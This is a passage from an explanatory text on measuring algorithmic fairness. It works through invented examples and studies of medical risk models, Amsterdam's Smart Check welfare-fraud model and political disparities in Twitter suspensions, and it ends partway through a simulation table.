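The care-management score's flaw was obvious once someone asked what the score predicted. A score meant to predict illness can be just as biased, though less obviously, if doctors miss more illness in one group than in another.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 patients. In group A, 200 are ill and doctors have diagnosed all of them. In group B, 400 are ill but doctors have diagnosed only 200, because the others rarely see a doctor. A developer trains a model to predict diagnoses from medical records. The undiagnosed patients have thin records, so the model flags them as rarely as it flags healthy people:

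| Patients flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and diagnosed | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Ill and undiagnosed | none in this group | 20 of 200 |
| Healthy | 80 of 800 | 60 of 600 |

An auditor who has only the diagnoses counts group B's 200 undiagnosed patients as healthy. The next table compares the auditor's results with the true ones:

| | Group A, either way | Group B, by diagnosis | Group B, by true illness |
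|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are ill | 5% | 5% | 29% |

The auditor finds no gap on any metric. The impossibility theorems allow this because the recorded base rates are equal. Yet the model misses 55% of ill patients in group B, compared with 20% in group A. Group B's patients are also sicker than group A's, both among those the model flags and among those it doesn't, which is the pattern Obermeyer and colleagues found.

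Improving the model's accuracy would not solve the problem, because even a perfect predictor of diagnoses would flag 200 people in each group and miss half of the ill patients in group B. The hospital could instead test a random sample of unflagged patients. If it tested 100 from each group, it should expect to find about 5 ill patients in group A and 29 in group B.

### Estimating a disparity when doctors miss cases

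Some conditions have no definitive test. Intimate partner violence is one, and by one estimate clinicians correctly identify only about a quarter of cases. HealthDay's *Multimodal AI Model Can Predict Intimate Partner Violence* (2026) describes a model trained on 673 women who had sought help at a hospital's domestic abuse center and 4,169 other patients. Some of those other patients may have been abused and never asked for help. If abused women in one group seek help less often, a model trained this way could underestimate that group's risk.

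Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, propose a method called PURPLE for estimating how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even if nobody knows how common it is in either. It relies on three assumptions:

1. Everyone with a diagnosis truly has the condition.
2. Within a group, doctors are equally likely to diagnose every true case, whatever the symptoms.
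3. Patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the condition in every group.

The chance that a patient receives a diagnosis is then a product of two factors:

chance of diagnosis = chance of having the condition, given the symptoms × chance that doctors diagnose a true case in that group

Here is an invented example with 10,000 patients in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
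| Patients with suspicious injuries | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Of these, diagnosed | 240 (12%) | 360 (6%) |
| Patients with other complaints | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, diagnosed | 160 (2%) | 40 (1%) |
| All diagnosed | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

Among patients with the same symptoms, those in group A are twice as likely to be diagnosed. Since the third assumption rules out a difference in their true risk, doctors must be catching twice as large a share of the cases in group A as in the other group. The equal overall diagnosis rates therefore don't show that abuse is equally common in both groups.

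In both groups, injuries lead to a diagnosis six times as often as other complaints do. PURPLE therefore gives injuries six times the weight, say 12 for an injury and 2 for any other complaint. Averaging these weights over everyone in each group gives 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 for group A and 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 for group B, so abuse is twice as common in group B. The true rates could be 4% and 8% if doctors catch every case in group A, or 8% and 16% if they catch half. We can't tell from the data which pair is right, but the ratio is two in both. With real records, a logistic regression estimates the weights for thousands of symptoms.

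Shanmugam and colleagues applied the method to adult women in two sets of emergency department records. One was a national sample of 33.1 million visits in 2019 and the other came from a single Boston-area hospital with about 293,000 visits. (These totals include the patients they excluded.) Each figure compares a group with all the other women in the data:

| Group | Relative prevalence, national | Relative prevalence, Boston area |
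|---|---|---|
| On Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) | 2.44 | 2.65 |
| On Medicare (mostly people aged 65 and over) | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| White | 0.82 | too uncertain to rank |
| Not legally married | no data | 1.48 |
| In the poorest quarter of zip codes | 1.16 | no data |
| In the richest quarter of zip codes | 0.87 | no data |

Raw diagnosis rates showed no consistent trend with income, but the corrected estimates fell as income rose, as earlier research on partner violence would predict. This suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women.

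The second assumption is doubtful for partner violence, because a doctor may suspect abuse more readily from a black eye than from a complication in pregnancy. PURPLE would then give too much weight to visible injuries. The researchers suggest checking whether a more flexible model predicts diagnoses better and whether the predicted diagnosis rates are accurate in every group. Their data passed both checks, but so would the data from the example in which the auditor found no gap. PURPLE would estimate from that example's flags and diagnoses that illness was equally common in both groups, although it was twice as common in group B. The undiagnosed patients in group B looked healthy in their records, which violates the second and third assumptions.

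Shanmugam and colleagues show that PURPLE underestimates the disparity if the same symptoms are more likely to mean abuse in the group where abuse is more common. The underestimate can be large enough to make the method identify the wrong group as worse affected, contrary to their conclusion that any group it identifies as worse affected really is. Suppose abuse is 1.2 times as common in group A, but the same symptoms are 1.5 times as likely to mean abuse there. PURPLE would report 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 and identify group B as worse affected. An error of this kind could reverse the modest racial difference in the table, but it would have to be very large to reverse the difference for Medicaid.

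### Four ways that groups of patients can differ

Correct labels would not make a model's performance equal across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) examines what to expect from the best possible model, one that gives each patient the true probability of illness given the information it uses. The paper describes four basic ways two groups of patients can differ.

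**Covariate shift** means that characteristics are distributed differently in the two groups, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk in either group. For example, one group might contain more smokers, while smokers of the same age have the same risk of lung cancer in both groups.

**Outcome shift** means that the groups have the same recorded characteristics but different risks, because of something the data leave out. For example, two groups might have identical blood pressure and cholesterol readings, but one has more heart attacks because it breathes more polluted air.

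**Label shift** means that an illness is more common in one group but produces the same signs in both. For example, an infection might be common in one region and rare in another but cause the same fever and cough in both.

**Presentation shift** means that an illness is equally common in both groups but looks different in each. A rash that appears red on pale skin may be hard to see on dark skin.

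The recorded facts help cause the illness in covariate and outcome shift, whereas the illness causes them in label and presentation shift. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

The next table shows when the best possible model is guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency (the same score means the same chance of illness in each group) or separation (the distribution of scores among ill patients is the same in each group, as is the distribution among healthy patients). The guarantee can depend on whether the model uses group membership.

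| | Sufficiency, group not used | Sufficiency, group used | Separation, group not used | Separation, group used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | yes | yes | no | no |
| Outcome shift | no | yes | no | no |
| Label shift | no | yes | yes | no |
| Presentation shift | no | yes | no | no |

Under covariate shift, patients with the same characteristics have the same risk regardless of group, so a model can satisfy sufficiency without using group membership. Separation usually still fails because the groups have different distributions of risk, a problem known as infra-marginality. If one group has more smokers, for example, a larger share of its members who stay healthy will be smokers with high scores.

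Under outcome shift, a model that doesn't use group membership gives patients with the same readings the same score, whichever group they are in. It therefore underestimates risk for the people breathing polluted air and overestimates it for everyone else. Adding group membership to the model corrects both errors.

The example test in the first section is a case of label shift. Its error rates are equal across groups, so it satisfies separation, but flagged patients' chance of being ill differs between groups, so it fails sufficiency. A model that used group membership as an input could report each group's chance, and ill patients in the two groups would then have different scores.

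Under presentation shift, where an illness looks different in each group, a model that isn't given group membership may apply the same rule to pale and dark skin and produce wrong scores for both. If the model is given group membership, its scores mean the same thing in both groups, but the illness may still be harder to recognize in one of them, just as coin flips are harder to predict in Hedden's room B.

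Removing race from a medical model therefore makes it satisfy separation under label shift, but it can also make the scores misleading for some groups under label, outcome or presentation shift. In all four cases, Pfohl and colleagues find no guarantee that the best possible model will perform equally well for every group. They would expect a good model to show a performance gap when the groups' health differs.

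### Reweighting patients to explain a gap

To interpret such a gap, Pfohl and colleagues suggest checking whether it remains after making the groups comparable on a chosen variable. Suppose that within a year 10% of fit patients and 70% of frail patients will return to the hospital, whichever group they belong to. A model flags everyone who is frail:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit patients | 800 | 200 |
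| Frail patients | 200 | 800 |
| False negative rate | 36% | 3% |
| False positive rate | 8% | 57% |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| All errors | 14% | 26% |

The model is wrong almost twice as often in group 2. To find out whether frailty explains this, the analyst takes four steps:

1. Combine the groups, which gives 1,000 fit patients and 1,000 frail ones.
2. Weight each patient by the chance that someone equally frail belongs to group 2. The weight is 0.2 for fit patients and 0.8 for frail ones, so the combined population now has group 2's mix.
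3. Calculate the weighted error rate. The model is wrong about 10% of fit patients and 30% of frail ones, so the result is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%.
4. Subtract this from group 2's actual error rate. The difference is zero, so frailty explains the whole gap.

Now suppose the model is wrong about 40% of group 2's frail patients, perhaps because of an unrecorded illness. Group 2's error rate rises to 34%. Across both groups, the model is wrong about 38% of frail patients, so the weighted rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 38% = 32.4%. The remaining difference of 1.6 points indicates that frailty does not fully explain group 2's error rate.

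That figure understates the problem, because most of the frail patients in the combined population come from group 2, so the analyst is partly comparing group 2 with itself. Weighting group 1 alone to match group 2 would give an error rate of 26% and a remaining difference of 8 points. But each frail patient in group 1 would then count four times. If there were only two such patients, each would count 400 times, and the result would depend almost entirely on them. Pfohl and colleagues prefer the combined population because its weights never exceed one. Their method can show that a difference remains, but it gives a poor estimate of its size.

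The right variable to match on depends on how the groups differ. Under covariate shift, matching on patients' characteristics explains the gap if the model doesn't use group membership. Under label shift, matching on the illness itself explains it. In other cases neither is enough, but if the model is the best possible and uses group membership, matching on its score explains the gap. Matching on the score also tests any model for sufficiency.

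A gap between groups can disappear after matching even if the model is bad. Suppose a model flagged all the fit patients and none of the frail ones. It would be wrong about 90% of fit patients and 70% of frail patients in both groups, so matching on frailty would remove the gap entirely.

An analyst also learns little from matching patients on characteristics that reveal their group. For example, computers can recognize a patient's race from medical images. If every image clearly belongs to one group, the weighted population contains almost nobody from the other group, and the difference will be close to zero however the model performs.

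### Results on census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested their predictions on simulated data, where they knew how the groups differed, and the results generally matched the predictions. They then used Census Bureau survey records from California to build models for two tasks. One task was to predict whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance.

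| Group | People, income task | Base rate | People, insurance task | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 104,642 | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 41,090 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 317,534 | 39% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 20,734 | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 8,590 | 40% |
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 236,842 | 30% |

On the insurance task, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group, and matching people on their other characteristics generally did not explain the differences in performance. People with the same recorded characteristics must therefore have had different chances of being insured, depending on their group. On the income task, adding race and ethnicity helped less and the other characteristics explained more of the differences, so this task was closer to covariate shift.

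On the insurance task, models that ignored race and ethnicity violated sufficiency for nearly all groups, although their scores were only slightly miscalibrated. On the income task, they violated it for the "Other" group, which makes up less than 1% of the data. Training a separate model for each group solved this problem, but adding group membership to the shared model did not. The researchers suggest that the shared model fitted the "Other" group poorly because the group had so few members.

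These tests can rule out some explanations, but they can't always show what causes what. If two groups differ both in their characteristics and in what those characteristics imply about illness, the data look the same whether the characteristics cause the illness or the illness causes them. Deciding which is true requires medical knowledge.

### When some patients are missing from the data

The data so far have included everyone the model is meant for, but hospital records often leave people out. Whether someone is missing can depend on both illness and group. The bail study had a related problem with selective labels.

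One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations includes 80% of healthy people from both groups, but 50% of ill people from one group and only 25% from the other. Suppose 1,000 people in each group have the same symptom, and 400 of them are ill:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people in the data | 200 | 100 |
| Healthy people in the data | 480 | 480 |
| Share ill in the data | 29% | 17% |
| True share ill | 40% | 40% |

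The best model for these data gives people with the symptom a score of 29% in group 1 and 17% in group 2. It looks perfectly calibrated, and people with the same score show no difference in outcomes between the groups. But for the people it will be used on, both scores should be 40%. If doctors offer treatment to people who score above 25%, they will treat people with this symptom in group 1 and turn away equally ill people in group 2.

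Matching patients on the symptom is also misleading, because the symptom would seem less dangerous in group 2 when the only difference is which patients were included in the data.

Missing patients do not always cause this much damage. If inclusion depends only on the characteristics the model uses, or only on the group, the best model that uses group membership remains calibrated for everyone. If inclusion depends only on illness, so that the data include 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people in both groups, the model will estimate a 57% chance of illness for everyone with the symptom. That estimate is too high by the same amount for both groups, so sufficiency still holds.

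Nobody can tell from the data alone which of these situations applies. An analyst who learned the inclusion rates from another source, such as a household survey, could correct the figures. Dividing 200 by 50% and 100 by 25% gives 400 ill people in each group.

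## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: comparing an algorithm with caseworkers

When Amsterdam built a model to flag suspicious welfare applications, it also measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly flagged people from different groups. This let the city compare the model with the process it would replace, as well as with perfect equality. Few authorities test their systems this thoroughly. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its welfare model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

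The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. This gave Amsterdam good reason to be careful. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), city officials hoped to show that an algorithm could treat people fairly.

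### What Smart Check predicted

The model, Smart Check, predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", meaning likely to contain a serious error, through either fraud or an honest mistake. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city's main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay back the excess.

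Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, the number of addresses on file and whether they had claimed benefits before. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts such as postal codes that can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up contributions from individual facts, so staff could see what had raised a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

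According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department decided on the benefit. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments may be late as a result. A wrong flag can therefore harm someone who ends up receiving the full benefit.

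The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the data had the selective labels problem, and the city admitted that the labels also depended on subjective judgment. More than half of the training cases counted as investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

### Equal shares of wrongly flagged people

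The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, so it compared each group's false positive share:

false positive share = wrongly flagged people in the group / everyone in the group

The false positive rate has the same numerator but divides by only the people whose applications were in order. If π is the group's base rate, then

false positive share = (1 − π) × false positive rate

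Suppose a model has the same 20% false positive rate as the example test in the first section. Groups A and B match the two groups in that example, and group C is larger:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Sound applications | 500 | 800 | 3,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 | 640 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
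| False positive share | 10% | 16% | 16% |
| Part of all wrong flags | 11% | 18% | 71% |

Groups A and B differ only in their base rates, but B has the higher false positive share because more of its members can be wrongly flagged. Group C is four times as large as B and has the same share. Size affects only the last row. Lighthouse Reports seems to be describing that row when it explains the measure as how wrongly flagged people were distributed across groups. Its article also sometimes uses "false positive rate" for the share.

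The city can calculate the false positive share by checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the others contain errors. The drawback of the share is that its denominator includes people whose applications contain real errors. If another 1,000 people from group B applied and all of their applications contained errors, the group's false positive share would fall from 16% to 8%, but applicants who had done nothing wrong would be just as likely to be investigated.

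### The first model

In May 2022 the city tested Smart Check on applications from the previous year. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

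Lighthouse Reports calculated several metrics for the first model. The base rates and false negative rates below follow from its figures:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

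As with COMPAS, the fairness metrics conflict. Flags were more likely to be correct for non-Dutch applicants, but among people with sound applications, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. The city decided not to use the share of flags that were wrong as its measure because it thought this focused on the model's efficiency rather than on the harm to vulnerable groups.

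The city's own measure made the disparity look smaller than the false positive rate did. Even if the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, compared with 26% for Dutch applicants. However, the base rates in the table resemble those in the training data and are a poor guide to how common errors are among ordinary applicants.

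### How reweighting works

The city tried to correct the disparity by retraining the model on reweighted data. Cases with more weight influence a model more, as if the data contained extra copies of them. Among applicants who had needed investigating, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating.

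A common way to choose such weights is to divide the number of cases one would expect if nationality and the label were unrelated by the actual number. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases from each group:

| | Actual cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, sound | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
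| Non-Western, sound | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 50%. Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, but the model could learn that certain address or benefit histories, more common in one group, were associated with being investigation-worthy. Reweighting weakens that association in the training data, which gives the model less basis for treating those histories as warning signs.

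In the city's tests, this almost eliminated the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that difference also increased. Changing how much an address or benefit history counts affects everyone with that address or history, whatever their nationality.

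When base rates differ, narrowing the gap in false positive rates can sometimes leave the gaps on other measures no wider, although Lighthouse Reports writes that another gap will invariably widen. The impossibility theorems rule out closing every gap at once, but changes to a bad enough model can narrow them all. For example, if a model flagged everyone in one group for no reason and assessed the other group carefully, assessing both carefully could narrow every gap. Smart Check did involve a tradeoff, because non-Dutch applicants had the higher false positive rate and flags on them were more often correct.

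The city also had trouble reproducing its own results when Lighthouse asked it to rerun parts of the analysis. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding error could explain, though they led to the same conclusions.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and some of the disparities reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

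Reweighting changes the data a model learns from, but it does not guarantee equal false positive shares among new applicants. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of sound Dutch applications and 24% of sound non-Dutch ones. If 40% of Dutch and 50% of non-Dutch applications in the test data contain errors, the false positive shares are both 12%. Among new applicants, errors might be rarer, say 10% and 30%. The shares would then be 18% for Dutch applicants and 17% for non-Dutch ones, even though the model would still wrongly flag the same percentage of sound applications in each group.

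Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where the model flagged too many people overall. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants, because errors were far more common in the training data than among them. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but it would not necessarily have removed the new disparities.

Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be a difference of 2.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

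### What the comparison with caseworkers showed

The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, whereas the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants. The first model's disparities were larger overall, but after reweighting, the model looked fairer than the caseworkers in the city's tests.

These results were useful because the alternative to Smart Check was a human process that also had disparities. The city council had already asked how the department prevented bias in handling applications, according to a letter from the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). Caseworkers elsewhere may have different biases. In checks on Dutch student grants, for example, staff selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

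Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. Both accounts could be true if staff knew the model's result, but then their reviews would not be an independent comparison.

The evidence on the model's effectiveness is also unclear. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers, but in the pilot the model led to more investigations, when the city's goal was to investigate fewer people. Its flags were about as likely to be correct as the caseworkers' flags. Flagging more people usually means including weaker cases, so a model that flags more people without a lower share being correct may be better at ranking applications. To find out, the city would have had to compare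 the model and the caseworkers at the same number of flags.

Both processes also relied on investigators to decide which flags were wrong. Suppose 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants are flagged, and 40 in each group have made real errors. If investigators also report errors in ten sound applications from non-Dutch people, they will record 60 wrong flags for Dutch applicants and 50 for non-Dutch ones. The investigators' harshness toward non-Dutch applicants would then make it look as if Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often.

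### Errors nobody looked for

Caseworkers' errors are hard to measure for another reason, which is that nobody knows how many errors they missed. Here is an invented example:

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80 | 60 |
| Errors found | 35 | 30 |
| Wrongly investigated | 45 | 30 |
| Errors missed, if 1% of uninvestigated people made one | 9 | 9 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 23% |
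| Errors missed, if 1% of Dutch and 10% of non-Dutch did | 9 | 94 |
| Share of errors missed | 20% | 76% |

The city's records would look the same whether caseworkers find errors about equally well in both groups or miss three-quarters of the errors that non-Dutch applicants make. An unnoticed error can also harm the applicant, who may later have to repay money they have already spent.

The false positive rate barely changes between the two scenarios (3.1% or 3.4% for non-Dutch applicants) because most uninvestigated applications are sound in both. The main uncertainty is therefore about missed errors and base rates, which also affects claims about how common fraud is. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, objected that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If caseworkers flag 7% of applicants and find no wrongdoing in more than half of investigations,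 they would detect problems in about 3% of applicants. The council's figure may count only the cases that investigators found.

### What a random sample would add

Investigating a random sample of all applicants would give an independent estimate of each group's base rate. The city could then estimate how many errors the model and the caseworkers each miss, and train a new model on people who resemble ordinary applicants. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, recommends random samples as the ideal basis for estimating error rates.

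Weerts interviewed 14 people who work with data in the Dutch public and semi-public sectors. Their objections included that inspectors may see little point in checking people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and that if errors are rare, a sample must be very large to find any.

The number of investigations needed depends on what the city wants to know. A few hundred could distinguish the two scenarios in the table. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 4%, the city would need to investigate about 5,300 people in each group. Across both groups, more than 10,000 of the people investigated would have sound applications, and some of them might face home visits or late payments.

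Random selection at least gives everyone the same chance of being investigated. The city could also make the burden on applicants much lighter by reviewing a random sample on paper, without consequences, as it did with the applications that the first model flagged. A paper review would miss some errors that a full investigation would find.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that showed enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not definitely say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. It had once projected savings of €2.4 million a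 year.

Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project, but the Participation Council opposed it. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. The city's website Open Research Amsterdam says only that the council provided valuable input. The council's criticism led the developers to use fewer variables and to remove age, but its main objection was to using the algorithm at all.

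Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that reweighting by nationality could leave smaller groups, such as migrant women, worse off without anyone noticing. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that ending the project meant returning to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Amsterdam has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates and adds that the council had always said so.

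Welfare recipients may also object to an algorithm for reasons that error rates do not capture. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than other people to accept more wrongful rejections in exchange for faster decisions by AI, and a right to appeal to a human increased trust only slightly. The article also says that Smart Check disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, but this claim combines results from the first model and the pilot.

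### Whether a model is the right thing to assess

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that it is a mistake to ask whether an algorithm is fair. In Narayanan's view, an algorithm's statistics have little to do with what happens to people, and studying the algorithm cannot show whether the whole system for making decisions is fair. Narayanan, a co-author of the textbook chapter *Classification*, wants researchers to study the organization, the people it makes decisions about and the society around them.

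Suppose Smart Check wrongly flags 12% of Dutch and 12% of non-Dutch applicants, which meets the city's standard exactly. If the employee who checks the flags catches two-thirds of the mistakes about Dutch applicants but only one-third of those about non-Dutch applicants, 4% of Dutch and 8% of non-Dutch applicants will be wrongly investigated. Conversely, careful staff could correct a biased model's mistakes.

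Narayanan also thinks that a focus on disparities hides other injustices. Even if COMPAS had shown no racial gap, people could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit. In the Dutch childcare scandal, he puts much of the blame on the lack of a way to appeal, and equal false positive shares would not have given wrongly accused parents one.

The same metrics can also measure the whole process. The city could calculate the share of each group that ends up wrongly investigated, whether the mistake came from the model or a caseworker. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) takes this approach in an audit of a public employment agency, using five years of real decisions to examine disparities throughout recruitment. Testing each step separately is still useful because it can show where a gap begins. In Amsterdam, a simple comparison of wrong flags revealed disparities in caseworkers'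 decisions as well as in the model's.

Narayanan would accept much of this reply, since he agrees in the essay that metrics can be useful for diagnosis and objects only to treating them as requirements to satisfy. The argument is strongest as a criticism of the city's decision to go ahead with the pilot once reweighting had closed the gap the city was measuring. It is a weaker reason to ignore the model's statistics, which contributed to the city's decision to stop.

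Dutch public bodies have adopted a similar position. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), guidance based on Weerts's study, states that quantitative methods alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by a Dutch state commission (Staatscommissie), finds that the law does too little to limit profiling. It also finds that governments often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic debate about whether it is desirable.

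Neither document settles whether a city should try again. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that nearly 30 Dutch organizations have written a non-binding agreement on how to use fairness methods in profiling. Weerts, who took part, thinks such algorithms could work in some cases if governments build them properly. But she doubts that they are worth the cost and suggests that preventing fraud might be better.

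## Social media suspensions: checking a disparity against politically balanced raters

Amsterdam could check its own files to see whom it had wrongly flagged, but researchers studying social media companies usually see only which accounts are suspended. They therefore need a standard from outside the company to judge whether two political groups behaved alike.

Republican politicians have long accused Twitter, now called X, of punishing conservatives for their views. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarizes a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand examined this claim. They randomly sampled 9,000 of 100,000 users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had shared #Trump2020 at least once, and half had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July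 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, so Trump users were about 4.4 times as likely to be suspended.

This 15-point gap in selection rates could come from unequal treatment, different base rates or both. The base rate here is the share of each group that broke Twitter's rules, which nobody outside the company knows. The researchers measured something related, the quality of the news sites that users linked to in the month before the election.

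### A standard that does not come from one side

Earlier studies found that conservatives shared more links to unreliable sites, but most relied on journalists or professional fact-checkers to decide which sites were unreliable. These raters may have political leanings of their own. Spence Purnell cites a survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left, in Jackson (2025), *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship*, a collection of scholars' answers to a US government inquiry.

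Mosleh and colleagues chose 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Eight fact-checkers and a panel of ordinary people rated how trustworthy each site was. The panel was a politically balanced sample of 970 Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The researchers also repeated the comparison using only the Republicans' ratings.

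Averaging ratings from a balanced panel can cancel out party loyalty. Suppose Democrats give a left-leaning site 4 out of 5 and a right-leaning site 2, and Republicans do the reverse. Both sites average 3, while a site that gets 1 from both parties stays at the bottom. The Republican-only ratings are a stricter check, because any party loyalty among those raters should favor the sites that Trump supporters share.

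The balanced panel gave relatively high ratings to the *New York Post* and the *Daily Mail* as well as the *New York Times*. Before It's News and Real News Right Now were among the lowest-rated sites. By these ratings, the median Trump user shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The fact-checkers' ratings also gave a fourfold difference, and Trump users still shared far more low-quality links when only Republicans did the rating.

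The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. One dataset recorded what survey respondents had shared on Facebook in 2016. In the 16-country survey experiment, conservatives were more willing than liberals to share false claims about COVID-19. The association held whether fact-checkers or the balanced panel rated the news sites.

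The size of such a difference depends on how one measures it. Nikolov, Flammini and Menczer (2021), in *Right and left, partisanship predicts (asymmetric) vulnerability to misinformation*, studied Twitter users who often shared political news in June 2017. They found that 95% of right-leaning users and 70% of left-leaning users had linked to a low-quality site at least once, a ratio of only 1.4. Their list of low-quality sites came from human judges, who may have been biased. On both sides, more partisan users shared a larger proportion of low-quality links.

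### What a politically neutral policy would produce

The *Nature* paper also simulated politically neutral enforcement. Rand reports in Jackson's collection that Trump users would still be suspended at much higher rates because of the quality of what they shared.

An invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose every link to a low-quality site carries the same chance *p* of suspension, whoever posts it. A user who shares *n* such links then has a chance of suspension of

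1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each Biden user shares 5 low-quality links and each Trump user shares 20, the results are:

| Chance of suspension per link | Biden users suspended | Trump users suspended | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
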